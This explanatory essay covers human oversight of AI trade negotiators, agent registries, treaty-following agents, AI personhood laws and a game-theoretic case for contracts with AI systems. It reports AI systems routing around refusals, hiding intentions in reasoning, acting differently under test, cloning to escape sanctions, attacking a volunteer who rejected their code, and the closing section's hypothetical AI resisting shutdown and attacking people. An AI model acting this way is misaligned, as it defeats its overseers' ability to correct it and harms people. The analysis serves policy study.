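Suppose A's AI agent bargains over thousands of product categories at once and sends 400 messages an hour. An official who spends three minutes on each message can check 20 an hour, or 5%. If the official picks messages at random and one of the 400 contains a disastrous concession, the official has a 5% chance of reading it. Checking every message would take 20 officials working without a break.

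A state could slow its AI negotiator down, since nothing forces states to bargain at the AI's speed. The state could also send its officials only the most important messages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar proposal from Microsoft for AI agents in general, in which only high-impact or uncertain actions would go to human reviewers.

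Sorting messages by importance is difficult because an action can look harmless on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The AI agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name doesn't show what the file contains. In a negotiation, one message might grant a 3% tariff on processed food, and another might accept B's very broad definition of processed food. An official who saw only the second message would probably approve it.

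Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rules. The volunteers saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
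| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. Adding the statement of combined effect may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. At 33 seconds a message, one official could review about 108 of the 400 messages an hour, and might still approve a quarter of the dangerous ones. The volunteers were unpaid and had nothing at stake, so trade officials may do better.

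Expertise seems to help people catch an AI's mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks and an AI agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden flaw. The flawed code passed the basic checks that participants could run, though the researchers had warned them that passing did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the flaw in 28 of 71 cases. Advanced programmers succeeded 57% of the time and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

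In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the flaw, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a ministry cannot count on its reviewers to ask for help when they need it. An obvious failure made participants more careful only briefly. They caught half of the hidden flaws in the task right after it, but only one in eleven if a task with correct code came in between. These last two figures come from 35 cases.

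Better displays may speed up reviewers without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned how an AI agent presents its work. The 12 people who tested the new display found errors faster, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

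Reviewers also get tired. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports, 80 of which involve people who had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. Similarly, if A's agent were forbidden to offer 4%, it might offer 5% with a rebate.

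The other side in a negotiation may want to tire the human reviewer, and could send hundreds of trivial proposals before the one it cares about. Google DeepMind researchers, whose work the Singapore Consensus cites, expect attackers to exploit approval fatigue.

None of these studies involved diplomats. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research in this field is either conceptual or uses artificial tasks. Diplomats have colleagues to consult and careers to protect, so the exact error rates probably don't carry over to them. On the other hand, the researchers knew the right answer to each task, which nobody does for a treaty.

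Software can enforce some rules more reliably than people can. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that records where each file came from and can block actions. It cut the share of unsafe actions that one AI agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. This was a different test from the one with volunteers, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a ministry would do well to leave numerical limits to software and have its officials judge questions such as whether a concession is worth making.

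### Approving the final text and ratifying it

A ministry in state A might prefer to let its AI agent bargain freely with state B and have a minister approve the finished text. This protects A legally, provided B knows that nothing is binding until the minister consents, but it does much less to protect A's bargaining position.

By the time the minister reads the text, B knows that A's negotiator was willing to lower the tariff to 3%. If the minister insists on 5%, B has little reason to believe that this is A's limit. B may also have made a concession in return for the lower tariff, such as opening its public contracts to A's firms, and would want to take that back. Changing one figure could therefore reopen the whole text. Trade negotiators often say that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. This rule lets each side withdraw an offer, but the other side still knows what was offered.

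The minister also sees the result of the bargaining but not how the agent reached it. A 3% tariff is easy to notice, but a clause that lets the other side choose the base year for a quota may not be. To judge the text, the minister needs to know what the agent offered, what it got in return and which alternatives it dropped. A summary by the same AI model may repeat the model's mistakes.

Officials would do better to approve each package of concessions before the agent offers it. They might then make five decisions a day instead of reviewing 400 messages an hour, and could still refuse a concession before the other side learned of it. The agent would remain free to argue, ask questions and explore the other side's interests within the limits of the current package.

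Ratification comes later still, and legislators can usually accept or reject a treaty but not rewrite it. A parliament that dislikes one tariff therefore has to weigh it against everything else in the text. It would want to know whether the government could have got a better deal, but if an AI agent did the bargaining, even the ministry may not know. Ratification also prevents the state from later escaping the treaty by arguing that the original acceptance was unauthorized.

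### Stopping the agent and auditing it

An off switch would have helped A's sleeping officials only if something had delayed the acceptance. For example, A's mail server could hold every acceptance until ten the next morning, which would barely slow talks that last for months.

The off switch should cut the agent's access to email and other tools, not just tell it to stop. A person must also be ready to take over, because the other side may interpret sudden silence as a breakdown in the talks. Stopping the agent does not recall anything it has already sent.

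An audit usually comes too late to change the deal, but auditors who compare many deals could find the small, steady losses that a weaker model may cause without breaking any rule. This is easier for a company with thousands of supplier contracts than for a state that concludes three trade agreements in a decade.

Auditors need records that would let them rerun the talks, and they need to know who approved what. They should also examine the agent's intermediate steps, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch AI systems' errors.

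### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a junior official with no power to hold back a message would not qualify.

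However, the Act would probably not require this of a tariff negotiator, even if the European Commission, which negotiates tariffs for all EU members, used it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, border control and the courts, but not treaty negotiations. The Act has no general exemption for diplomacy, but it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would therefore not cover a system that a defence ministry used only to negotiate an arms treaty.

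The Act also never mentions AI agents by name. Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that its division between the "provider" who develops a system and the "deployer" who uses it stops working when, for example, a ministry connects a freely available model to live databases. This seems overstated, because under Article 25 a deployer that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. But Osmond and Jego are right that an agent's permissions largely determine what it can do. Oversight rules for AI negotiators should therefore start with what the agent can send without approval.

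States outside Europe can join the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. The convention requires its parties to ensure adequate transparency and oversight where AI could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but lets them decide the details. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It would seldom apply to tariff talks, but it might apply to talks on sharing police data.

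Voice of America reported that in November 2026 the US treasury secretary said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after their talks included this agreement.

A state that wants to oversee its AI negotiator will therefore mostly have to write the rules itself, or agree on them with the other side.

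### Registered agents and expiring credentials

B also has an interest in how A oversees its agent, because B needs to know whether a message from A's system counts. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an architecture, called AULA, that would build the answer into the software. Applied to the tariff talks, it would work roughly as follows:

1. A's ministry enters its AI agent in an independent public registry, which links the agent to a legal person who is responsible for it.
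2. The ministry writes the agent's limits both as legal text and as clauses that software can check.
3. Before each significant act, separate software compares the act with the clauses. It can allow the act, block it or refer it to a responsible official.
4. The agent presents a digital credential to B's system, showing whose authority it has and how far that authority extends.
5. B's system checks the credential against the registry's signed records, and refuses to deal with the agent if the credential is invalid.

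In the tariff case, the separate software would have blocked the 3%. If that software had failed, B's system could still have detected that A's agent had authority to negotiate but not to conclude a deal.

A could revoke the credential at any time. If B did not learn of this, it could still rely on the credential until it expired, so a runaway agent with a one-hour credential could misuse its authority for at most an hour after A revoked it. Any credentials the agent had passed on to other agents would also become invalid. If the agent had copied itself without permission, the copy might keep running, but it would have no valid credential of its own.

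A copy could still deal with anyone who accepts unregistered agents, so refusal works only where the other side checks. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that the benefits of registration depend on how many participants register. Refusing an agent is also easier than verifying it. According to the same paper, banks have begun to block external AI agents from customer accounts, partly because they have no agreed way to verify them.

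Governments have started work on common standards. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents with the backing of 54 governments, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Standards can define how an agent proves its identity and what records it must keep, but governments have to decide who must comply and what happens to those who don't.

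Weak identity checks also make it harder to stop an AI system for some users only. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Biometric Update reports that the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

AULA's effect on harm is still unproven, and a simulation to measure it was under way in November 2026. The architecture also cannot make officials pay attention to what the software refers to them. If there are too many referrals, it can narrow the agent's authority or require a second approver. It also records the name of the person who gives each approval, so A's parliament would have someone to question. But if that person had 400 messages an hour to approve, the record would only make them another moral crumple zone.

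### Treaty-following agents

A valid credential would not assure B that A will keep its promises after the talks. To solve this problem, *Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, proposes agents that would refuse instructions that breach a designated treaty.

Suppose that A and B have properly concluded a treaty that caps A's tariff at 3%, and that A's customs service uses a treaty-following agent to set duties. Local producers complain, and a minister tells the agent to charge 5%. The treaty allows a temporary increase if imports "surge", and imports have risen by 20%. In the version that Maas and Olasunkanmi describe, the agent would reason through the problem before acting:

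1. It looks for conflicts between the instruction and the treaty, and finds that 5% exceeds the cap.
2. It identifies the relevant clauses and considers plausible interpretations of "surge".
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law, or the rulings of a tribunal that the treaty has set up, and ranks the interpretations.
4. It estimates how likely a 5% tariff is to breach the treaty, and compares this with the level of legal risk that the treaty treats as acceptable.
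5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest a lawful alternative, such as consultations with B. Otherwise it charges 5%.

A full legal analysis of every act would take a lot of computation, so the agent might do one only in doubtful cases, or reuse stored reasoning from similar cases.

This design limits what officials can do with the agent, whereas most human oversight gives them more control. The minister could still breach the treaty by ordering customs officers to charge 5% by hand. But she would need people to carry out the order, and they might object or leak it.

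A treaty-following agent would not necessarily have prevented the original 3% deal, because the 5% limit was in a mandate, not a treaty. But it might have detected that a special rate for B would breach A's duty under world trade rules to offer State C the same rate.

### Objections to treaty-following agents

The agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. When Deeks and Hollis asked language models to identify rules of customary law, the models described the correct method but had not followed it. Training can make this worse. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which models that were penalised for expressing bad intentions in their reasoning learned to hide those intentions. A's agent might therefore choose the interpretation that suits A and then produce a respectable argument for it.

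Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that states may not need to see the agents' true reasoning. States could instead test the agents on many cases until both sides accept the results, much as people trust a consistent judge without being able to read the judge's mind. This is a good answer for routine questions but a weaker one for unusual questions, because models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. If an agent committed an obvious breach, both states would also want to know why.

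Two agents could also reason honestly and still disagree. A's agent might call a 20% rise in imports a surge, while B's might not. States are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests when choosing among defensible interpretations. One solution is to write more detailed treaties, since software can read very long texts quickly. For example, a treaty could define a surge as a rise of 30% within a year. But states would have to negotiate every extra definition, and each one could create new ambiguities.

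The other solution is a tribunal whose rulings all the agents must follow. It could decide hypothetical cases before any dispute arose. This would keep the final say with people, but states may come to resent such a body. The World Trade Organization's appeal body, for example, stopped hearing new cases in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members.

Finally, B has to know that A's customs service is running the treaty-following agent and not a modified copy. Inspectors could compare the model in A's data centre with the approved version. They could also monitor the data centre's energy use for signs of computation that does not appear in the agent's written reasoning. Another option is to make every agent connect to a certified server that audits a random sample of its legal judgments. A would have trouble hiding a large data centre, but inspectors would have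 to repeat their checks whenever A updated the model.

B needs little verification for a tariff treaty, because its exporters would notice the first time customs charged them 5%. Verification matters much more for promises that a state can break in secret, such as a ban on using AI agents to automate AI research inside government networks. A would also be least willing to admit inspectors to those networks. States may therefore find treaty-following agents easiest to trust for agreements like the tariff treaty, where they need them least.

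## Proposals to give AI systems a limited legal personality

Some proposals would give certain AI systems legal personality in domestic law, so that they could hold money, make contracts or be sued in their own names. A treaty-following agent, by contrast, would obey a treaty without having legal status of its own. A state can grant legal personality by statute, but it cannot make an AI system a party to treaties that way.

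No state appears to have granted an AI system legal personality. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that a humanoid robot called Sophia had become a citizen, but Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, considers the announcement a likely publicity stunt because the government never released any documents to support it.

### A bundle that can be divided

Lawyers have traditionally defined a legal person as anything that has legal rights or duties. Under this definition, a legislature could make a computer a legal person by giving it a single duty. The legal scholar Visa Kurki, whom Liebman cites, thinks the definition does not match how courts use the word "person". For example, laws against cruelty arguably give animals rights, but American judges do not treat animals as persons.

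Kurki describes legal personality as a bundle of elements, none of which is necessary or sufficient. The active elements include making contracts, suing and being liable for harm. The passive ones include owning property and being legally protected from injury. A baby has many passive elements and hardly any active ones. She can own a house, and a guardian can sue on her behalf, but she cannot sign a contract or commit a crime.

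The bundle theory lets lawmakers ask which elements of legal personality would be useful for an AI agent, instead of whether the agent deserves to be a person. But some elements depend on others. A seller who sued an AI agent over an unpaid bill and won could not collect unless the agent owned something. And if the agent owned money, either it or someone acting for it would have to be able to sue to recover that money from a thief.

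### Companies, ships and a river

| Entity | Can it own property? | Can it make contracts? | Can it sue? | Can others sue it? | Who acts for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Directors and employees |
| Ship in American maritime law | No | No | No | Yes | The owner, if the owner comes to court |
| Whanganui River | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two human guardians |

A company has most of the bundle. Its debts are normally its own, so its shareholders lose only what they invested.

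People can sue a ship, but it has almost none of the other rights and duties of a legal person. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that a ship can cause enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court can arrest the ship and sell it if the owner does not pay. Courts can do this without treating the ship as a person, and in 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated such a claim as one against the ship's owners. Courts could likewise seize money that an AI agent controls without making the agent a person.

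New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, after more than a century of claims by local Māori, who regard the river as an ancestor. Two guardians, one nominated by the Māori groups with interests in the river and one by the government, speak and act for it and must take responsibility for its liabilities.

An AI agent could also have a guardian, but the guardian's job would be hard to define. Leibo and colleagues point out that an owner can change or destroy property at will, whereas a guardian must act for the ward's benefit. People can broadly agree on what is good for a river, such as clean water, but it is much less clear what would be good for A's tariff negotiator. A guardian who put the negotiator's interests ahead of A's would also defeat the purpose of using it. Guardianship seems better suited to another of their examples, an AI system that has kept a community's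 history and language for generations. A guardian could protect such a system from deletion because people value it, whether or not it can suffer.

### Trustees and electronic persons

In 1992 the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. One objection was that the system could not compensate anyone for its mistakes, and Solum replied that it could carry insurance. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) credits Solum's essay with establishing that the question was legitimate, but finds little practical guidance in it.

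In a February 2017 resolution on robots and civil law, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of paying for the damage robots cause, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. A long-term option was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in fields such as robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against the European Parliament's proposal for a legal status for robots. They argued that the proposal overestimated what robots could do and would help manufacturers escape responsibility. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because people stand behind a company and direct it. The Parliament's resolution was not binding, and the Commission never proposed the status. By October 2020 the Parliament had changed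 its position, and its new resolution on liability started from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality.

### Companies run by AI systems

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argues that existing company law already allows something similar. The founder would take four steps:

1. Form a limited liability company and become its only member.
2. Write an operating agreement under which the company does whatever an AI system decides.
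3. Transfer the AI system and some money to the company.
4. Resign as a member.

Under Bayern's proposal, an AI system would control a limited liability company with no members, but would not itself be a legal person. The company could own property, make contracts and go to court like any other. Many US state statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, though Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override this rule.

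The law professor Lynn LoPucki sees the same possibility as a danger, because such companies could help people evade responsibility and commit crimes. Brensing thinks laws requiring companies to disclose their real owners have partly dealt with this concern. The American law now does much less than Brensing suggests, because in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it.

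### Agents without owners

Leibo and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, want lawmakers to assemble a different bundle of rights and obligations for each kind of AI system. For example, a court might be able to sanction a system that had no right to vote. Their hardest case is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it later causes harm, there may be nobody to sue.

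Leibo and colleagues think that requiring every agent to have a person or company responsible for it would not be enough, because owners can die or hide behind anonymous companies. Even a known owner may argue that they did not control or foresee what the agent did.

The argument about foresight is the weakest. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that courts ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Under strict liability, the argument would not apply.

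For agents with no owner, Leibo and colleagues suggest registering the agent itself as a legal person. They would also require some agents to hold capital or insurance, an idea they take from Roman law. A Roman slave owner could give a slave a fund for doing business and was liable only up to the fund's value. Under their proposal, a court could take an agent's money or cancel its registration. The few companies that supply large models could then refuse to run the agent.

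An AI agent would be harder to seize than a ship, which is valuable in itself and cannot copy itself. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and return under a new name, so they would record which agent created which. Agents also need computing power and some means of payment, and the authorities could catch them at the points where they obtain or use these.

It is less clear that many ownerless agents would register. Someone hiding their ownership of an agent is unlikely to enter it in a public register or give it any capital. The proposal would work best for agents whose owners had planned ahead, but those owners could have named a successor in their wills instead.

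### Duties without rights

Brensing also describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to design AI agents as "legal actors" with duties, such as refusing unlawful instructions. A single legal duty would make such an agent a person under the traditional definition, but not under Kurki's theory, which treats personhood as a bundle of elements and requires more than one of them.

Imposing duties without rights has a precedent in American slavery, when courts held enslaved people criminally responsible while the law treated them as property. This was a grave injustice because they were human beings. The same objection would apply to AI agents only if they had interests of their own that the law could disregard.

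The practical difficulty is enforcement. Liebman notes that liability would probably require some rights in return, such as the right to own property. A state could avoid granting such rights by shutting down agents that break the law, or by fining developers whose agents carry out illegal orders. The agent's duty would then serve mainly as a safety standard for the people who build it. Other scholars want AI systems to own property because they think it would reduce the risk of conflict between AI systems and humans.

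### Who pays for a 40 million euro loss

Suppose an AI agent with legal personality holds a reserve of 1 million euros. It mistakenly shuts down the software that runs a port and causes losses of 40 million. If only the agent is liable, the victims recover 2.5% of their losses and bear the other 39 million themselves.

Lawmakers could require the agent to hold more capital, require insurance, or keep the deployer liable. The sums below are invented for illustration.

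| Who is liable | Money available | Share of the loss covered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Reserve of 1 million | 2.5% |
| The agent | Minimum capital of 10 million | 25% |
| The agent | Reserve of 1 million and insurance of 20 million | 52.5% |
| The deployer | Assets of 15 million | 37.5% |
| The deployer | Assets of 15 million and insurance of 20 million | 87.5% |

A cap on liability can also encourage firms to use AI agents for ventures that are harmful overall. For example, an agent might have a 90% chance of earning a firm 2 million euros and a 10% chance of causing others a loss of 40 million. On average, the venture does 2.2 million euros more harm than good. But if the firm can lose only the agent's 1 million reserve, it makes 1.7 million on average, so it has a reason to go ahead.

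Minimum capital is an expensive way to prepare for rare disasters. If each of 1,000 agents had to hold 40 million euros, their owners would tie up 40 billion. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a 40 million euro loss, expected losses would total 40 million a year, so an insurer could cover each agent for 40,000 euros a year plus its own costs and profit. Minimum capital rules for companies are far too low to cover such losses. A German limited company, for instance, needs only 25,000 euros.

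Insurance is cheaper when losses at different agents happen at different times, as they usually do. But if thousands of agents run on the same model, a single flaw could make many of them fail on the same day. Insurers also have little experience on which to base premiums, so they may limit cover or refuse to offer it.

It seems best to keep the deployer liable and require insurance in case the deployer cannot pay. The deployer would still have a reason to be careful, and victims would have two sources of compensation. Neither measure requires treating the agent as a legal person, just as many countries require car insurance without treating cars as legal persons.

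A limited reserve is less of a problem for people who choose to deal with the agent. A seller who receives an order for 110,000 euros' worth of components could first check the agent's registered capital or ask for payment in advance, but accident victims have no such opportunity. There is therefore a reasonable case for letting an AI agent trade with limited liability, as companies do, but hardly any for limiting what its accident victims can recover.

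Brensing proposes a compromise in which the AI system works through an operating company with a restricted purpose. People would control a holding company above it, and the holding company would bear the ultimate liability. Brensing reports that a pilot using limited companies in the EU is under development. Victims are well protected if the holding company has enough money, but that protection comes from the holding company's liability, and the AI system's status adds little.

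Legal personality would not help A with its own 40 million euro loss in the tariff case either. If A had given its AI agent 1 million euros and then sued it for accepting 3%, A could win back only its own money.

### Hiding behind an artificial person

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that people would use artificial persons to avoid their own responsibilities. A firm could move its riskiest work to an AI system with few assets and let the system take the blame. Liebman cites their warning that powerful people could exploit legal personality for AI systems.

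Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay by a bioethicist, calls this "responsibility laundering". The essay begins with an AI agent that submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. The person responsible for the agent later told him anonymously that the agent had acted on its own with little oversight.

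The bioethicist proposes "authorized agency" instead of legal personality. A publicly named person would set the limits on what an agent may do, remain answerable for it even if it exceeded them, and have an absolute right to switch it off. The Matplotlib incident supports the requirement to name someone, but it is weaker evidence against legal personality, because the owner hid behind an agent that had none.

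AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) offers three replies to the objection that people would hide behind AI persons:

- **Lawmakers can keep companies responsible.** A statute could make the agent liable in addition to its deployer, not instead of it. This answers the objection, but it means that the agent's own liability matters mainly when nobody can find the deployer or the deployer cannot pay.
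- **The agent might behave better.** An agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing them might deter it from breaking the law, even if it is not conscious. AI Frontiers acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether this would work.
- **Without personality, nobody may be liable.** If an agent causes harm and no person was at fault, victims may have no one to sue. This is a good argument against relying on fault alone. It is much less persuasive if deployers are strictly liable, which AI Frontiers itself mentions as a possible solution for today's language models.

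### American laws against AI personhood

According to AI Frontiers, legislators in 12 American states introduced bills between 2022 and 1 September 2026 to rule out legal personality for AI systems in advance, and four of the bills had become law by then.

| State | Status | What the law or bill does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects |
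| North Dakota | Law, 2023 | Gives a general definition of "person" |
| Utah | Law, 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI and ten other categories |
| Tennessee | Law, April 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state's code |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026, but not law by September | Would deny AI personhood |
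| Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington | Bills pending in June 2026 | Would deny AI personhood |
| Kentucky | Bill announced in September 2026 | Would confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability |

Of the four laws, only Idaho's and Utah's are outright prohibitions. AI Frontiers lists North Dakota's as a ban, but Liebman reports that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill. FastDemocracy, a bill tracker, describes Tennessee's law as a clarification of what "person" means in the state's code.

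The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) also denies legal personhood to weather, plants and astronomical objects. It defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of another kind of person. It is unclear whether the law would stop a court from letting someone sue an AI agent that had no other legal rights or obligations.

The early laws had little to do with AI. Idaho passed its law before the release of ChatGPT, and the law's sponsor warned about legal rights for orangutans and trees. The sponsors of newer bills worry about AI. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that have appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who tried to run AI systems for public office. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* quotes Cody Maynard, the sponsor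 of Oklahoma's bill, who thinks AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, sponsored the Kentucky bill.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Maynard's bill passed the Oklahoma House by 94 votes to 2, and that its sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto AI. The bans do little to prevent this. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of the bills, argues that existing law can already hold several parties responsible where appropriate. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, which addresses the problem more directly and did not require legislators to decide whether AI can be a person.

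The bans also leave Bayern's route open because, as AI Frontiers notes, they do not settle whether an AI system may run a company. Liebman cites Linda Halsey, a legal scholar who wants Idaho to repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal personality of companies that AI systems operate.

The Regulatory Review objects that the laws close the question permanently, and suggests that they should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. "Permanently" is too strong, since any later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. The immediate effect is to stop judges from developing some form of AI personality case by case, as they might otherwise have done. An expiry date would still be useful, because legislators seldom return to old laws without a reason. It would be especially useful for bills such as the one before the Ohio Legislature, which would also declare AI systems "nonsentient".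 Whether a machine has feelings is a question of fact, which legislators cannot settle by vote.

The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges Utah's ban as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review.

### Refusing agents that have no owner

*Law at the Speed of AI* takes the opposite approach to Leibo and colleagues. Its AULA architecture requires an identified legal person behind every agent. The paper leaves open whether deployers should be strictly liable, but argues that they could manage and insure the risk only if there were reliable records of who is responsible for each agent.

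Both proposals rely on registration and on companies that turn unregistered agents away. They differ on what should happen to an agent whose owner has died. Leibo and colleagues would let it continue under its own name, with its own capital at stake. Under AULA's rule, it would lose access until another person accepted responsibility for it.

AULA's rule is better for victims because a person or company always answers for the agent, so compensation isn't limited to the agent's reserve. The main argument against it is that some ownerless agents may be doing important work. Leibo and colleagues mention agents that settle disputes, direct payments or manage a supply chain, and cutting one off suddenly could cause more harm than letting it run.

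Solving this problem does not require legal personality either. When a company fails, a court can appoint an administrator to keep it running while the administrator looks for a buyer. A court could do the same for an AI agent, and the administrator could find it a new owner or wind it down over several months.

Neither proposal deals with agents that stay unregistered. Making such an agent a legal person would let its victims sue it but would not provide money to compensate them. The authorities would still have to find its servers and shut them down, which they could do whether or not it was a legal person.

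## Proposals for agreements between humans and AI systems

In the tariff case, the AI agent bargains for State A, but a more capable system might have goals of its own and bargain for itself. Some researchers think people should be ready to make agreements with such systems, because a system that can get part of what it wants by trading has less reason to take it by force.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, develop this idea furthest in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They propose giving some AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully harm them. The purpose is to protect humans, so the argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

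### Why conflict might be the default

The argument concerns AI systems that have goals conflicting with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and are moderately powerful, meaning that people cannot reliably control them but could still defeat them in a fight. Having a goal here only means acting in ways that tend to bring about a particular result.

Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. A developer whose system shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so the developer has a reason to shut the system down or retrain it. The system could not achieve its goals after that, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the government would take the developer's side, so the system also has a reason to disable them.

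In the table below, "attack" means trying to disable the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the system down. Each cell lists the AI system's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI system gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although each could have got 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing its choice alone.

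Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace would be easier in games with other payoffs. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest game to escape. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but not evidence that conflict is likely.

### Why penalties and basic protections are not enough

Threatening the AI system with penalties would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Humans could instead give it a right not to be shut down, while still making it work for them almost all the time:

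| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The AI system now prefers obeying to attacking while humans exploit it, and humans prefer exploiting it to ignoring it. The result is peaceful but fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI system more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would then do better by ignoring it, in which case it would attack.

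The AI system would also have reason to doubt that the right would last, because everything it gains from the right is a loss to humans.

### How trade changes the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary contracts between people and AI systems. People might, for example, give an AI system computing power to use as it likes and receive a vaccine design in return. They propose these rather than a mutual promise not to attack, which would be worthless because a successful attack would leave nobody to enforce it.

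Each sale is a small prisoner's dilemma unless a court can enforce it:

| What happens | Buyer / seller, no enforceable contract | Buyer / seller, enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both perform | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Only the seller performs | 5 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Only the buyer performs | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Neither performs | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Without a court, each side does better by cheating. With one, the cheat has to pay damages, and both sides do better by performing.

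A gain of 3 is tiny compared with 5,000, but the two sides can trade again and again, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds each side has earned 5,001, and the large game looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 / more than 5,000 |

If humans trade, the AI system now does better by trading too. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack should attack. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Salib and Goldstein accept that both equilibria exist, but argue that the higher payoff from trade should draw both sides towards it.

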